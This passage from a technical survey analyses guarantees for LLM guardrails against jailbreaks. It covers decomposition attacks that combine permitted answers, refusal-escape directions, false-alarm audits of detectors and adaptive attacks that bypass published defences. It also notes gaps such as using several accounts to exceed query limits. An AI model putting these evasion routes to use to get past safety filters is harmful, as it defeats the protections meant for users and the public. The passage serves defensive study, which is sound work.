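The arguments so far concern a single prompt or reply. Glukhov and colleagues add that a user can obtain something forbidden by asking for permitted parts in separate conversations and combining them. The rival cook does this by asking the soup chatbot about one detail at a time. Even if every question had a valid certificate and a correct verdict, the cook would still get the recipe. Enlarging the set of rewordings around each question wouldn't help, because none of the questions is a rewording of the forbidden one.

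The attack is also limited, because the user has to know which parts to request and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a user could ask a model for a recipe one letter at a time, but would have to know the recipe already.

A follow-up paper asks what a guarantee against such users would look like. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much the answers increase a user's confidence in a forbidden conclusion. If that confidence rises from $p$ to $p'$, the leakage is

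$$p' \log\frac{p'}{p}.$$

The factor $p'$ gives more weight to a user who ends up nearly certain. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02, although confidence grows ninefold in both cases.

Their guarantee limits the expected leakage over $k$ questions, whatever the questions are. If each answer leaks at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the total is at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for the way the answers depend on each other, which disappears under certain independence conditions. One way to meet the limit is to answer only some of the time. The system gives its real answer with probability

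$$t = \min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{largest possible leakage from one answer}},\,1\right)$$

and otherwise returns nothing.

Suppose the rival cook has narrowed the secret ingredient to four equally likely candidates, and one answer could reveal which it is. That answer would leak $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ nats of information. If the restaurant allows a total leakage of 0.139 nats over ten questions, each may leak 0.0139 on average, so the chatbot can answer only 1% of the time. The paper proves that usefulness falls by the same factor for everyone whose questions go through this mechanism, including a diner who asks about celery because of an allergy.

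This guarantee directly addresses composed answers, but it needs a list of forbidden conclusions and assumptions about what users already believe. It also needs a reliable count of each person's questions, and someone with several accounts can exceed $k$. A more general theorem in the paper is less pessimistic, since it allows users to learn a great deal about subjects unrelated to the forbidden ones. The people who lose useful answers are mainly those whose legitimate questions overlap with dangerous ones.

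A defender can also examine many prompts at once. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes testing whether a batch of prompts differs statistically from harmless traffic. This could expose a series of questions that look harmless individually, but harmless prompts usually outnumber the suspicious ones and make the difference harder to detect.

### When a larger region forces mistakes

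Certified sets for single prompts face a simpler obstacle. Let $r_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance from a request to the furthest rewrite that keeps its meaning, and $r_{\text{change}}$ the distance to the nearest text that needs a different verdict. A certified ball of radius $r$ covers all the rewrites without forcing a mistake only if

$$r_{\text{keep}} \le r < r_{\text{change}}.$$

No such radius exists when the nearest text with a different meaning is closer than the furthest rewrite, as it was for the cat sentences.

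*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr et al., 2020) demonstrates the effect on images of handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues altered images to change what people see without changing the classifier's answer, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. They tested a classifier with certificates for 87% of its test images. It agreed with human labels on 63% of the images that an automated method had altered within the certified distance, and on 12% of the images altered by hand.

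The researchers designed these images to change the digit, so the figures don't show how often the classifier would be wrong in ordinary use. But the certificates guaranteed many of the errors, because they also covered strokes that turn one digit into another.

A distance aligned with human judgement would solve this, but finding one is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. With such a distance, a defender could classify every input correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example.

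The same reasoning applies to sets of any shape. If a defender could list exactly the rewrites that keep the purpose of each harmful request, the list would be a perfect filter for disguised requests and nobody would need a certificate. A certificate is useful only when the set is simpler than the problem it helps solve, so we should expect the set to misclassify some borderline rewrites. For a guardrail, the defender can choose whether to make the set too large, which blocks some harmless prompts, or too small, which misses some attacks.

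### Can a model refuse on meaning alone?

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for the trade-off inside the model. They treat a prompt as a point in a continuous space and consider small movements away from it. Some movements change how harmful the request seems to the model. The rest should ideally have no effect on whether the model refuses, but some do, and the paper calls these *refusal-escape directions*.

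Suppose a model's tendency to answer is given by the score $-3u + 2v$, where $u$ measures how harmful the request seems and $v$ is some feature of its style. The model refuses when the score is below zero. A harmful request with $u = 1$ and $v = 0$ scores $-3$, so the model refuses. If $v$ rises to 2, the score becomes 1 and the model answers, although the request seems just as harmful. The refusal-escape direction is the score's slope with the part due to $u$ removed, which here is the $v$ direction.

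In symbols, let $J$ describe how small changes to the input $X$ affect the model's final internal state, let $Y$ be the direction in that state that separates answering from refusing, and let $U$ contain the input directions that affect perceived harm. The refusal-escape direction is

$$R_Y(X) = P_{U^\perp}\!\left(J^*Y\right),$$

where $J^*$ carries $Y$ back to the input and $P_{U^\perp}$ removes everything that lies in $U$.

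The paper's main theorem concerns a model with no such directions near harmful prompts. To remove those directions, the model's shared components must compute one particular function near harmful prompts, but to answer harmless prompts well, they must compute another function elsewhere. Both functions are *analytic*, which is a strong form of smoothness. If two analytic functions agree on any small region, they agree everywhere. For example, an analytic function that equals $x^2$ between 0 and 1 can't equal $x^3$ between 2 and 3. So unless the two required functions are identical, no setting of the model's weights gives both perfect safety and unchanged usefulness.

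This result depends heavily on exact equality. A polynomial can come arbitrarily close to $x^2$ on the first interval and to $x^3$ on the second, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that almost achieves both aims. Chen, Liu and Cao also concede that partial suppression may be enough in practice, and they don't prove that the two functions differ in every real model. If a model sends different prompts through different components, the smoothness assumption holds only while the route stays the same, so the theorem may not connect harmful prompts with harmless ones.

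A certificate also requires less than the theorem does, because only the *decision* has to stay the same and the score can change. If the style feature in the example could never exceed 1, the score would never rise above $-1$ and the model would always refuse, even though a refusal-escape direction exists.

The experiments used five models and five kinds of jailbreak, with 100 pairs of plain and disguised prompts for each combination. Adding blank placeholder tokens to a harmful prompt exposed refusal-escape directions, which accounted for nearly all of the shift from refusing to answering along the path to the jailbreak. But the researchers represented harmful meaning by a single direction, chosen so that the refusal-escape direction was zero before they added the placeholders. Removing one direction from a space with so many dimensions often leaves nearly everything else, so accounting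 for a high share of the shift is weak evidence that the model's representation of the harm stayed the same. Comparing the results with failed jailbreaks and harmless rewrites, as the researchers suggest, would be a better test.

### A disguise can have a certificate too

A certificate doesn't show that the verdict is right, however large the certified set is. Its existence also doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input. Cullen and colleagues state both points in a theorem.

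Suppose a guardrail blocks a plainly worded harmful request and is certified to block every prompt within three edits of it. Suppose it also allows a disguised version ten edits away, and is certified to allow every prompt within five edits of that version. Both certificates are valid, although the two verdicts conflict.

According to Cullen and colleagues, no theory supports the heuristic that successful disguises have small certificates, which is based on attackers' tendency to stop soon after crossing the boundary. In their view, only the absence of a certificate is reliable information, and it is a reason for the defender to be careful. They also warn against showing certificates to untrusted users, who could learn from them where successful attacks can't be.

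If certified sets grouped requests by their actual meaning, a plain request and its disguised version would belong to the same set and couldn't have opposite certified verdicts. The defender would then only have to get the plain request right. But if the guardrail misjudged it, the certificate would guarantee the same mistake for every rewording.

Closeness of meaning is also a matter of degree. A long chain of small rewordings can lead from a harmful request to a harmless one. If every prompt in the chain had a certificate that covered the next prompt, the guardrail would have to treat both ends the same way. A guardrail that blocks the harmful request and allows the harmless one must therefore leave at least one prompt in the chain without such a certificate. Some image classifiers handle this by abstaining in a margin between classes, but a guardrail eventually has to allow or block each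 prompt.

### Guarantees for named kinds of rewriting

If full coverage is out of reach, a defender can name the transformations that a certificate covers. One way to get a proof without a radius or a vote is to reduce every version of a prompt to a standard form before classifying it. Let $c$ be the function that does this and $h$ the classifier that follows. If $c(t(x)) = c(x)$ for every transformation $t$ in the class, then

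$$h(c(t(x))) = h(c(x)),$$

however many times an attacker applies the transformations. A guardrail that first converts prompts to lower case, for example, gives the same verdict to all $2^{30}$ ways of capitalising the letters in "What is the recipe for the house soup?", or about a billion prompts.

Standard forms don't exist for every kind of change. A perfect one for programs is impossible, because comparing two standard forms would show whether the programs behave the same, and Cohen proved that no algorithm can always decide this. For ordinary paraphrases, a language model could restate each prompt in plain words, but nobody knows how to prove that it would restate every paraphrase of a prompt in the same way.

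Such a certificate assumes that the guardrail classifies the standard form correctly, that the listed transformations never change the correct classification, and that attackers use only those transformations. A defender has to revise the list whenever a more capable model can interpret a new kind of disguise.

### Error rates over paraphrases

A statistical guarantee covers most rewrites from a given source, not every rewrite. It usually assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. If a new prompt is exchangeable with 19 reference prompts, it has a one in 20 chance of getting the highest of the 20 scores, whatever classifier produced them. A detector that flags only prompts scoring above all 19 references therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

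*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) applies this idea to paraphrases of harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, five widely used classifiers rejected 5–92% of the paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. Setting a separate threshold for each prompt, based on its paraphrases' scores, brought these false alarms to 11–23%, but it also reduced jailbreak detection from 36–100% to 10–42%.

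After this correction, four of the five classifiers caught only 10% to 14% of jailbreaks. The classifiers still flagged harmless prompts at close to the same rate, so at these thresholds they hardly distinguished jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 caught 42%. Punjabi suggests using the method to find out which classifiers have learned to treat paraphrases alike, which seems more promising than using it as a defence.

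The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed attacks. It also assumes that a harmless prompt is exchangeable with its paraphrases, which is doubtful if a person wrote the prompt and a machine reworded it. Exchangeability should make the ranks of the scores uniform for any classifier, but Punjabi found that they were far from uniform. Tied scores could explain some of this, but the assumption may be false.

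A matching guarantee for attacks would need a random sample of the disguises that attackers will use. If a guardrail caught all 300 disguises in such a sample, a defender could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 1% of the disguises attackers will use. Smaller samples support much weaker claims. Pratap and colleagues note that, at the usual 5% significance level, even a unanimous vote needs at least six random copies to show that most possible copies would get the same verdict. By their formula, a unanimous vote of six shows only that at least about 54% would.

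However, attackers search for the 1% that works rather than sampling at random, and then reuse it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had found attack success rates near zero. Fixed test sets can therefore greatly overstate robustness.

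Other statistical methods have similar limits. Rauba, Wei and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether a chosen change to the input alters the distribution of a model's outputs. The result is evidence only about that change. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) controls the risk from an AI system's calls to outside tools, but requires the fields of those calls to be exchangeable within each role. This is a demanding assumption, because fields from the same task may well be related.

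*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) instead assumes that the source of attacks will change. Its detector uses a moving window of recent prompts, and the paper proves that prompts from before a change stop affecting the decision after a fixed number of steps. The detector helps a defender notice that an old error rate may no longer apply, but it doesn't provide the new rate.

### Checks on outputs

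A guarantee about outputs can cover every prompt at once, without a perturbation set. Filtering outputs for an exact word gives such a guarantee, but only for that word. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader version for chatbots with a narrow task, such as customer support. Its method, VALID, uses a second, smaller guide model that is trained only on text that belongs to the task and does not receive the user's prompt as input.

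In simplified form, the chatbot may give a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ only if its own probability for that reply, $L(y \mid x)$, is at most $c$ times the guide's probability, $G(y)$. If the chatbot gets one attempt and otherwise refuses, then

$$\Pr(\text{reply } y \text{ to prompt } x) \le c\,G(y) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Suppose the guide assigns a probability of $10^{-60}$ to an essay on lock-picking, and $c$ is $10^{20}$. Then no prompt can make the chatbot produce that exact essay with a probability above $10^{-40}$. This holds whether the attacker uses role-play, a cipher or something new, because nothing on the right-hand side depends on the prompt.

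Bounding the probability of one lock-picking essay isn't enough, since many essays could contain the same information. A defender would need to bound their combined probability under the guide. The method also assumes that unwanted text lies outside the chatbot's subject. But the restaurant's secret recipe is about soup, so the guide might assign it a fairly high probability. The assumption doesn't suit a general-purpose assistant either, since it has no narrow subject.

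Broader output checks rely on a classifier to recognise harm, so they are supported by test results instead of proofs. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested safety filters with 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and found that they reliably detected most jailbreaks. Some advanced attacks got past the filters, but doing so made them less effective overall. This loss may shrink as models improve, since stronger models lose less of their ability when they answer disguised requests.
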